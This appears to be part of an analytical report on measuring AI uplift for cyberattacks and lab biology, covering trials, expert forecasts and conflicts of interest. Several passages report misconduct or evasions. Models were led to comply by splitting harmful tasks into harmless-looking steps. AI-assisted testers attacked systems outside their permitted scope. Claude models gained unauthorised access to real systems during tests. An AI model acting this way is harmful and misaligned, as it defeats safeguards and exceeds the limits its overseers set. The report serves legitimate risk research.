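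The results probably differ because puzzles have a definite answer, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. In an open network, someone has to decide which of many weaknesses is worth pursuing. The two studies also used different models and agents, so they can't confirm this explanation. They do show that an agent working alone can do better or worse than a person using it.

### What the trials leave out

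A trial is externally valid if its result also holds for other people, tasks and conditions. The table shows how some differences between these trials and real attacks probably distort the estimates of uplift.

| Difference from real attacks | Measured uplift is probably |
|---|---|
| No defenders who detect and stop attackers | Too high if AI makes attacks easier to notice |
| No criminal tools or services for people without AI | Too high, because real attackers start from a higher baseline |
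| Little time to learn to work with AI | Too low |
| Models that refuse some requests | Too low for attackers who have unrestricted models |
| Volunteers instead of people with a real motive | Too high or too low |
| Few or no elite attackers | Unknown for that group |

Active defenders could change the results most. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked systems outside the area they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without AI. The AI group made 505 such attempts and the other group made eight, though four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's total. Criminals don't have a permitted area, but careless scanning gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder.

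Tests on undefended networks can overstate or understate the uplift from AI. Suppose AI raises an attacker's success rate from 20% to 40% on an undefended network. If defenders would stop 30% of the successful attacks made without AI and 60% of those made with it, the rates fall to 14% and 16%, and the uplift drops from 20 points to 2. If AI instead helps attackers stay hidden, a test without defenders would understate the uplift. Sperisen and colleagues now call for tests with active defenders, though these cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

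The group without AI may also do worse than real attackers would without it. Criminals can buy malware or use scripts written by more skilled people. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for that work in the past year. Many people in a no-AI group may therefore be working without tools they normally rely on, which would make the measured benefit of AI larger than it would be for people who had never depended on it.

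Secret use of AI has the opposite effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the comparison group may use models without permission. Suppose AI adds 30 points for anyone who uses it, but 10% of the comparison group use it secretly and 20% of the AI group ignore it. The trial would measure 30 × (80% − 10%), or 21 points. Researchers can reduce this error by recording screens, as Yu and colleagues did.

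Practice with AI probably matters too. Tang and colleagues found that people with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores. A one-day trial can't show what a novice would learn in six months of daily use. Even a six-month trial couldn't easily separate the effect of practice from that of better AI, because the model would probably change during that time.

Refusals affected the trials to different degrees. Half of RAND's AI users had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those users needed at least three follow-ups. Wan and colleagues used a version of Llama without moderation, while Yu and colleagues chose a setup that seldom interrupted authorised tests. RAND's result may fairly reflect how much those models helped people who faced the same safeguards, but it probably understates how much unrestricted versions would have helped. However, safeguards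 may not reduce uplift much, since Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when someone split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

Study participants and real criminals have different motivations, which could make the estimates of uplift too high or too low. Yu and colleagues paid everyone about $150 for completing the study, so participants lost no money by giving up on a hard target. A criminal who needs the money may persist without AI, and would gain less from the encouragement that seems to have helped RAND's novices get started. But a persistent person also has more time to get useful work out of an agent.

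None of these trials tested a hostile state's best teams. The experts in the Meta and reverse-engineering studies gained little or nothing, but they used models that are now about two years old, so their results don't show that skilled attackers gain little from current AI. Anthropic's specialists got far more working Firefox exploits from Claude Mythos Preview than from an earlier model, though nobody measured how many the same people would have produced without AI.

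## How expert predictions compare with trial results

A controlled trial can test experts as well as AI if the experts predict its result before anyone knows it. The cleanest such test comes from biology. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved in building a virus, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome.

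### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The trial gave 77 of them access to leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but almost no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

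The forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median predictions reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the uplift each pair of medians implies. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points | Uplift as a multiple |
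|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

If the overall median prediction had been right, about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would have succeeded. Four did, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

The trial had only nine successes, so its estimate of uplift is imprecise. The 95% interval for the multiple runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every multiple in the table. In percentage points, the interval is roughly −10 to +7, which excludes all three predicted gains, though it only narrowly excludes the superforecasters' prediction. The forecasters clearly expected too many successes with AI, but the results are still consistent with AI doubling a very small chance of success.

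The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists were furthest off, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the forecasters at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time, but none of their four tests of the differences between groups was significant at the 5% level. The smallest *p*-value was 0.065, from the test that compared the virologists' prediction for novices with AI to everyone else's.

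The ranking also changes if we score the forecasts on the uplift multiple instead of the success rates. The virologists' medians imply an uplift of 1.3 times, the closest of the three to the result. This also matches the 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks using a statistical model that pooled evidence from all the tasks. The virologists' main error was in the baseline, because they thought nearly a third of novices could do the work with the internet alone. Their forecast might have been good enough for someone who needed only the multiple, but it overestimated the share of novices who could build a virus with AI by a factor of nearly eight.

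In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, AI users did better at growing cells (69% succeeded with AI and 55% without) and at producing the virus (18% and 12%), but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% and 18%). Multiplying these averages gives a 2.0% chance of completing all three tasks with AI and 1.2% without it, an uplift of 1.7 times. The actual rates of completing all three were much higher, and AI users did no better than those without AI. Multiplying fails because a novice who manages one task is far more likely than average to manage the others, which is also true of the steps of a cyberattack.

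### How little the risk estimates moved

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

The question was about 2028, when models will be much better than those in the trial, and it also covered accidental leaks from laboratories, which have little to do with novices and chatbots. This may explain why the change looks small for people who had expected five times as many successes with AI as there were.

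Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, only about double, although AI had made novices five times as likely to succeed. In SaferAI's formula for expected harm, a fivefold rise in every attacker's chance of success would multiply the harm by five. The forecasters apparently thought that much of the risk came from people other than novices or depended on other obstacles.

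Forecasters' accuracy about the trial was only weakly related to their estimates of harm. Before the result, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median risk of 0.18%, close to the median of 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of all forecasters' estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. This spread narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the result may not explain all of the narrowing.

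After learning the result, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures could be too low. RAND and the non-profit SecureBio examined the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). A 2026 model recommended the right ones. Wrong advice was therefore an obstacle as well as lack of hands-on skill, and better models may already have reduced it.

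### A different measure gives a different uplift

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. The AI models included several that Active Site also used, but this time the uplift was large. Novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it is larger than the increase in the share of right answers, which was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

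On one test about human pathogens, the average score rose from 10% to 41%. On a long virology task, however, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which may have removed the need for AI's help. (An accidental omission from the participants' instructions makes this result less reliable.)

An expert who predicted a threefold gain for novices would have been about right in this study but wrong in Active Site's. The two studies tested some of the same models, so much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Earlier studies also vary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a biology experiment with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and a later trial that found uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and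 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4.

A single trial can produce several different figures for uplift. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, all 40 participants broke into the outer network, so AI's uplift on that measure was zero. The researchers also gave points for each security problem, with more for severe ones. People with AI averaged 66 points and people without it 27, a ratio of 2.5, but the ratio of the medians was 4.3. The AI agent working alone scored 76, more than the average for people with AI, but it never reached an internal machine. An expert's prediction of uplift in this trial could be right or badly wrong depending on which result we compared it with.

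### What programmers believed about their own speed

Practitioners often judge uplift partly from their own experience of working with a model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tested how reliable such impressions are. Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

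| Source of the figure | AI's effect on the time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, prediction | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed that AI had cut the time to about 80. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the outside experts' error, because Becker and colleagues gave them details of the study and offered them money for accurate answers.

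The programmers' forecasts of how long each job would take correlated with the real times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They were good at predicting which jobs would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would change the times. A security specialist could similarly predict which attacks are hard but misjudge how much AI helps with them.

The slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part.

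A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. It saves 25% of her time overall. If she withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%. As penetration testers come to depend on AI, trials of attackers could develop the same problem.

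The follow-up changes the estimate of AI's effect but doesn't make self-reports more trustworthy. According to METR, the first trial is the only study to compare people's own estimates with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. It had just 16 participants, so the usual size of the error remains uncertain.

People have reported even larger gains since then. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for extra, less important tasks that it does quickly. A penetration tester could truthfully report that a model tripled the number of scripts she wrote, but a criminal whose script output also tripled might steal no more than before.

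METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. They could see public work from two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

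People other than programmers also overestimate AI's help. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people do so on simple tasks. In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them with and without AI help, and the researchers measured completion times in a separate sample.

By contrast, Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks of Active Site's trial, novices who had AI came to believe that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The experts in SaferAI's pilot were more like the novices without AI, because they worked from written descriptions of tasks and didn't watch anyone struggle with the AI's advice.

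### The missing test of cyber estimates

Nobody appears to have published predictions of RAND's cyber trial before its results came out, and Aguirre and colleagues mention none in their summary. SaferAI's pilot collected expert estimates for a different situation, so they can't be checked directly against RAND's results, even though the figures look compatible. SaferAI's experts thought that the models of early 2025 raised a crime group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, a gain of 5 to 10 points. On its easiest attack chain, RAND measured gains of 18 points for novices and 5 points for technically trained people.

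| | SaferAI's pilot | RAND's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A crime group | Individual novices and technically trained people |
| Task | Develop and deploy malware after successful phishing | Complete a whole attack chain |
| Baseline | 25%, which the organisers supplied | The success rate of participants without AI |
| AI models | Models of early 2025, such as o1 | Mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
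| Safeguards | None | Half of the AI users met refusals |
| Time | Not specified | Eight hours |

The baseline alone could greatly change the comparison. A rise from 25% to between 30% and 35% multiplies the starting rate by 1.2 to 1.4. If the same multiple applied to people who start at 10%, they would gain 2 to 4 points, while people who start at 60% would gain 12 to 24. The difference in models also matters, because the pilot's experts expected more uplift from models that could solve harder tasks. Their estimate of 5 to 10 points wasn't for the newer models in RAND's trial.

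RAND's trial was too small to be a strong test of the experts' predictions, even if the conditions had been identical. An expert who predicted 5 points and another who predicted 30 could both claim that the trial supported them.

Yu and colleagues provide a partial check on practitioners' judgement. They surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 60 of whom usually give AI a goal and let it plan and carry out the work. Of those 60, 43% named straying outside the permitted targets as one of their most frequent problems, more than any other problem. In the trial, all 20 AI users began by handing over the whole task, and 15 tested forbidden systems. The practitioners had correctly identified a major problem, but this doesn't show whether they could have predicted the size of the uplift. Yu and colleagues could have tested that by also asking them how many people in each group would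 reach the internal network.

A proper test of expert predictions would add little to the cost of a trial. The organisers would show experts the full plan, including the models, participants, tasks and time limit, and ask each for a range for the success rate in each group and for the difference between them. The three estimates would show whether an expert who got the uplift wrong had misjudged AI or, like the virologists, mostly the baseline. In an essay for METR, a co-author of the Active Site trial wrote that it cost $1.9 million and that predictions recorded in advance were "a very useful reference point".

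### How far the lesson carries over to attackers

Experts overestimated how much AI helped people in both the Active Site and programmer trials. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, but RAND's cyber trial had similar results to Active Site's. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI did better at 21 of 22 laboratory steps, but no more of them finished all the core tasks than novices without AI. RAND's novices also gained most at the start of an attack and almost never completed the harder chains. If experts had predicted RAND's results from the models' test scores, they might well have overestimated how much AI would help.

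The trials may also overstate how wrong experts were about real attackers. METR points out in its essay that such trials measure a model's ability together with the participants' skill at using it. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have used images to help diagnose failed experiments. A criminal with months to practise might get much more from the same model.

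The programmer trial is a weaker guide to cyberattacks. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI slowed the programmers down partly because they knew their large, mature projects so well. An attacker usually faces an unfamiliar system and may need code that only has to work once. The attackers most like the programmers in the trial are probably gangs that maintain their own ransomware, since they may have knowledge of their code that no AI model has.

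The biology result is harder to apply to cyberattacks because biology work requires laboratory skill. An AI model can explain how to keep cells alive, but a person has to handle them. In a cyberattack, an agent can run a command, read the error message and try again without a person's help. Sperisen and colleagues showed how much this matters with an agent that solved all of RAND's challenges.

The computer-based biology study also suggests that people can be the limiting factor. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone scored 49% on one molecular biology test, while novices using AI scored 25%. Unlike Active Site's novices, an attacker whose work happens entirely on a computer can let an AI agent do it.

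Experts overestimated how much people would gain from the chatbots of 2025 and underestimated how quickly models' own hacking ability would improve. The first error probably matters more for attackers who ask a chatbot for advice and do the work themselves, so experts' estimates for them may be too high. The second may matter more for attackers who hand most of the work to an agent, in which case the estimates may be too low. Halving every estimate of cyber uplift because virologists expected too much of novices would make any underestimates worse.

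People still take part in attacks that use AI agents. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, participants intervened 1,131 times, and in nearly half of those interventions they told the agent what to do next. Criminals also have to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and avoid arrest. The overestimates in the other fields may be a better guide to how much AI helps with that work.

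## How employers and clients may bias expert estimates

The outside experts who misjudged the result of METR's programmer trial could earn money for accurate answers. People who estimate how much AI helps cyberattackers seldom have that incentive, and many work for an organisation that would benefit from a particular answer.

| Group | What a high estimate could bring | What a low estimate could bring |
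|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | Customers who buy more protection | Customers who doubt a rival's product |
| AI developers | Publicity for a powerful model | A release with fewer safeguards |
| Evaluators whom developers pay | More testing work | A client who is pleased to release on time |
| AI safety organisations | Attention, donations and influence on policy | A reputation for caution |
| Well-known sceptics | Little | Approval from an audience that expects scepticism |

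Bias in developers' estimates is the hardest to correct for, because a developer can gain from either overstating or understating the danger. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra delayed parts of the release, but it also served as advertising for a model that could break into a widely used browser. Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that readers should for now almost entirely discount what AI companies claim. That would protect readers from exaggeration, but not from a company that understates a danger so it can release a model.

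An expert whose employer or client has an interest in the answer isn't necessarily biased. Halstead and Righetti work for a non-profit that studies AI risks, yet their estimates implied a much lower yearly chance of a major worm than those of the superforecasters or the security experts they surveyed. Irregular was OpenAI's contractor, and its findings on Astra were less alarming than OpenAI's own rating. Two cases can't show that non-profit researchers or contractors are unbiased in general, but they are a reason to consider how an estimate was made as well as who the expert worked for.

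### How accurate reports can mislead

Selection can make an honest expert's estimate as wrong as a deliberately slanted one, because experts see only some attacks and publish only some of what they see.

Suppose a security firm investigates 1,000 attacks, of which 100 involved AI. It writes up half of the AI cases, because customers want to read about them, and 5% of the others. It therefore publishes 50 cases with AI and 45 without, so AI appears in 53% of its published cases but only 10% of the attacks it investigated. Even if every report is accurate, an expert who learns about attackers from such reports may sincerely overestimate how many use AI.

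Anthropic's analysis of banned accounts, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), raises a similar problem. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Anthropic included only accounts that it had enough detail about, so the share could have risen even if attackers hadn't changed, because the company got better at investigating complicated attacks. The sample probably leaves out people who asked for one phishing email and left, since they wouldn't have provided enough detail. Even the least skilled people in it used about 16 attack techniques on average.

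In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained how a few answers can dominate a survey's estimate of national cybercrime losses. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who wrongly reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the total. Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out because nobody can report a negative loss. A vendor that wants a striking total has little reason to question the answer that produced it, so the estimate can be inflated without anyone cheating.

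*A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, provides the best evidence that security companies are selective about which attacks they report. It compares the companies' public threat reports with those of independent research centres. The companies concentrated on advanced attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can rarely afford expensive protection. The study isn't about AI, and this kind of selection wouldn't necessarily inflate estimates of uplift. If reports mostly describe highly skilled attackers, and novices gain more from AI, experts who rely on those reports could underestimate how much AI helps.

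Vendors' marketing more often suggests that AI uplift is large. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says security marketers frequently claim that AI has begun a revolution in cybercrime. It argues that criminals usually innovate because they have lost a source of income, not because a new technology has appeared.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

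*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". A research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management published the working paper in April 2025 with Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. Two of the four authors worked at MIT. The other two were Safe Security's co-founder, who was also its chief information security officer, and one of its threat researchers.

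Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted all of those groups' attacks, without determining whether each attack involved AI. LockBit contributed 815. This method would have counted all 815 even if LockBit's members had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

The evidence for the labels was also uneven. For Funksec, the smallest of the eight, with 74 attacks, the paper cites a report by the security company Check Point whose title describes the group's ransomware as AI-powered. For Akira, with 314 attacks, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That is a prediction about future attacks, but the attacks in the count had already happened.

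The total of 2,811 attacks seems to cover only ten ransomware groups and only 2024, although the paper gives the period as 2023–2024. Another table in the paper lists ten groups whose 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. The 80.83% appears to be the share of those attacks that came from eight of the ten groups. If all other groups together had carried out 2,000 attacks that year, the eight groups' share of all attacks would have been 47%, even with the same generous labels. The table's title also calls all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share of the 2,811 attacks 100%.

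Even a correct count of this kind would measure adoption, not uplift. The paper's wording also claimed more than its method could support. Its title calls the attacks "AI-Driven", and its summary for executives says that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Journalists repeated the stronger claim. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

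Security researchers objected later that year. Kevin Beaumont called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He said he monitored many of the groups and that the claim about them was untrue. He also objected that the paper treated Emotet, an old malware family, as an example of AI. Marcus Hutchins complained that the paper counted a group as using AI if it was known to use AI for anything at all, and never explained how its authors knew. He had tracked many of the groups in his job and was sure they didn't use AI. He added that several of them had disappeared before 2023.

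The objection about method is decisive, and anyone can check it by reading the paper. The defunct groups damage the paper's credibility but don't affect the percentage, because they appear in a separate section on what AI-powered ransomware can do, and all eight groups in the count had attacks in 2024. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. The critics' claim that the groups did not use AI is harder to check. Someone who monitors a gang can see its malware and negotiations, but may not know whether a member asked a chatbot for help. Neither critic published evidence to settle this, so the share of attacks that involved AI remains unknown.

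MIT Sloan removed the paper and told readers it was updating the paper after recent reviews. Michael Siegel said his team was working on a new version as fast as possible. He said its main points were that criminals' use of AI was rising and that someone should find a way to measure it. The school also rewrote its article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, keeping the advice to companies but dropping the statistic. In May 2026, more than a year after the paper came out, the article still described the paper as "being updated". Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* called the withdrawal temporary, but no revised version appears to have been published.

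Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board. The error favoured Safe Security, which sells cyber risk management and benefits when executives believe that AI drives most ransomware. This doesn't show that anyone slanted the result on purpose. The authors may have believed in the threat and stopped checking once they had a number that fit that belief.

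### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Both sides of the 2026 argument over Claude Mythos Preview had commercial interests, and later tests settled part of the argument. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It restricted access and offered up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations that would use the model to secure important software. Such an announcement could reflect real alarm, marketing or both.

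The most widely cited reply came from AISLE, which sells a rival AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave small, cheap models the code that contained two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. All eight found the first flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the second, which was subtler and in OpenBSD. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". Each company had emphasised its own product, since AISLE sells a system and Anthropic sells a model.

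Fort acknowledged that AISLE had already isolated the relevant code, so its models didn't have to search a large program, and that they only described possible attacks without building any. People who cited the work often left out these limits, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester. The essay also describes an experiment by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Semgrep gave earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the files that contained the same two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE's prompts gave more context and, for OpenBSD, hinted at the cause of the flaw, which may explain much of the difference in results.

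A reader then noticed that one of AISLE's small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the flaw had been fixed. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. If one function in 1,000 had a flaw, a model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would raise 666 false alarms for each real discovery. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the corrected function closely resembles the flawed one. But a model that notices a flaw when someone shows it the right place may still be of little use for finding flaws.

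Results on real software were also mixed. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools and dismissed it as a marketing stunt. In Firefox, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that the developers fixed in April. Earlier AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. Stenberg's result is good evidence that those tools were strong, but weaker evidence of what Mythos would find in less carefully searched code.

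Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated the two skills that Anthropic had announced together. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos, or from tests on which both scored near the maximum.

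Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had paid for much more searching. If a company spends five times as much on a search and finds three times as many flaws, the new model might be better than the old one, worse, or equally good. A fair test would give both models the same budget and the same unsearched code.

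In government tests, Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also succeeded on the institute's own simulated company network, which Opus 4.6 never completed. Newport, one of the sceptics, had written that early independent tests made Mythos look like a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks, but tuning for public benchmarks would not easily explain either result.

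Anthropic was therefore largely right about exploitation, but its claim about finding flaws remains uncertain. The sceptics were right that older and cheaper models could already do more than the announcement suggested. None of this evidence measured uplift for attackers. Neither did the most dramatic later report, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). A US official said the model had found the flaws in an authorised test, but without a comparison, we can't tell how many the government's own specialists would have found on their own.

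### Evaluators who depend on developers

AISI is a government body, but most outside evaluators have closer ties to the companies they test. A developer can choose the evaluator, pay for the work, set the time limit and decide how much of the results to publish. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the developer may need its permission to test an unreleased model.

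An evaluator hired by an AI developer has a conflict of interest, but there is no good evidence of how much this changes estimates of cyber uplift, or in which direction. The direction is hard to guess because the evaluator may not know which answer the client wants. A developer about to release a model may prefer a low estimate, while one selling restricted access to security teams may welcome a high one.

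Control over the records is a more concrete problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner, whose setup had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Preparing transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, helped it find a fourth in August that the search had missed. The company deserves credit for reporting the cases, but outsiders could not have found them in the transcripts, which only Anthropic and its partner held.

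No published study appears to compare uplift estimates from experts with different types of employers, and existing panels are too small for such a comparison. Suppose five members of a nine-person panel work for vendors and four for universities, and individual answers typically vary by 15 percentage points around their group's average. The groups' true averages would have to differ by about 28 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bias of 10 points could easily go unnoticed and still distort a risk figure.

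A larger study could also separate the effect of the client from that of the expert's job. If a vendor and a developer jointly commissioned a survey, the organisers could randomly choose which sponsor to name on each questionnaire. A difference between the two sets of answers would show that experts adjust their estimates to the client. If vendors' staff gave higher estimates whichever sponsor was named, their experience or employer would be a likelier cause.

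### What the remedies can fix

Disclosing who employs the experts is the easiest remedy, but the MIT case shows its limits. The title page listed Safe Security as the employer of two authors, and Sivesind mentioned the company in his first sentence, but he still repeated the figure as fact. Disclosure gives readers a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show them how far to adjust the figure. Publishing the list of groups and the reason for each label helped more, because critics could use them to find the error.

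A mixed panel helps only if its members' biases differ. Suppose six experts from security vendors overstate uplift by 10 points and three from AI developers understate it by 10. The average is still 3.3 points too high, and the median is 10 points too high. Adding specialists from other security vendors would make the panel look more diverse but wouldn't change these errors much, since all the vendors benefit when attacks look more dangerous. Organisers could instead publish the average for each type of employer beside the overall figure, provided the groups are large enough to protect members' identities.

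Anonymity protects experts who disagree with their employers, such as an AI developer's employee who expects a model to help attackers a great deal but doesn't want her manager to know. It fails if her employer can recognise her from her written reasons, and it is hard to prevent that on a panel of nine. Anonymity also doesn't correct selection bias, because an expert who has seen an unrepresentative set of attacks will sincerely report the wrong figure. And readers can't take into account who gave each answer, unless the organisers record affiliations and analyse them.

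Outside replication did the most to advance the Mythos dispute. AISLE had published its prompts and results and used models anyone could download, so a reader could find the false alarms within days. Few outsiders could test Anthropic's claims as quickly, because the company had restricted access to the model for safety reasons. A developer in that position could give several independent groups access, let them choose their own tests and agree in advance that they may publish whatever they find, except details that would help attackers. Replicating tests of what a model does can't directly check a guess about how many criminals will use it.

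Scoring rules try to change the incentive itself by making honesty pay. The Brier score, for example, works as a penalty. If an expert believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, then:

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when the expert states the probability she believes. If she believes it is 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 60%.

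The incentive may be too weak to matter, though. Suppose organisers paid each expert $700, roughly what the GovAI survey paid each respondent, multiplied by one minus the expert's Brier score. An expert who believes the probability is 30% would expect to lose $63 by saying 60%, and only $7 by saying 40%. A vendor's employee could easily gain more than either amount from a headline. A public record of scores over many questions might be a stronger incentive, because future clients could see it.

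A scoring rule also requires that someone eventually learn the answer to the question. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of that, and the expert receives a fixed fee otherwise, her expected cost of saying 60% falls to $6.30. Most uplift questions are never answered, so scoring is more useful for predictions of a planned trial's results.

Whoever resolves the question must also have no stake in the answer. If experts forecast the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI, and a vendor decided which attacks counted by using the method in the MIT paper, those who guessed 80% would score best. An independent team could instead examine a random sample of attacks under rules it published in advance.

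With such a sample, scoring could reveal estimates skewed by selective evidence as well as exaggerated ones. Suppose an analyst has read only the published cases of the security firm in the earlier example and honestly gives each new attack a 53% chance of involving AI. If the true share is 10%, her average penalty will be about 0.27, compared with 0.09 for someone who says 10%. After a few dozen cases, she would have good reason to doubt that the published cases were representative.
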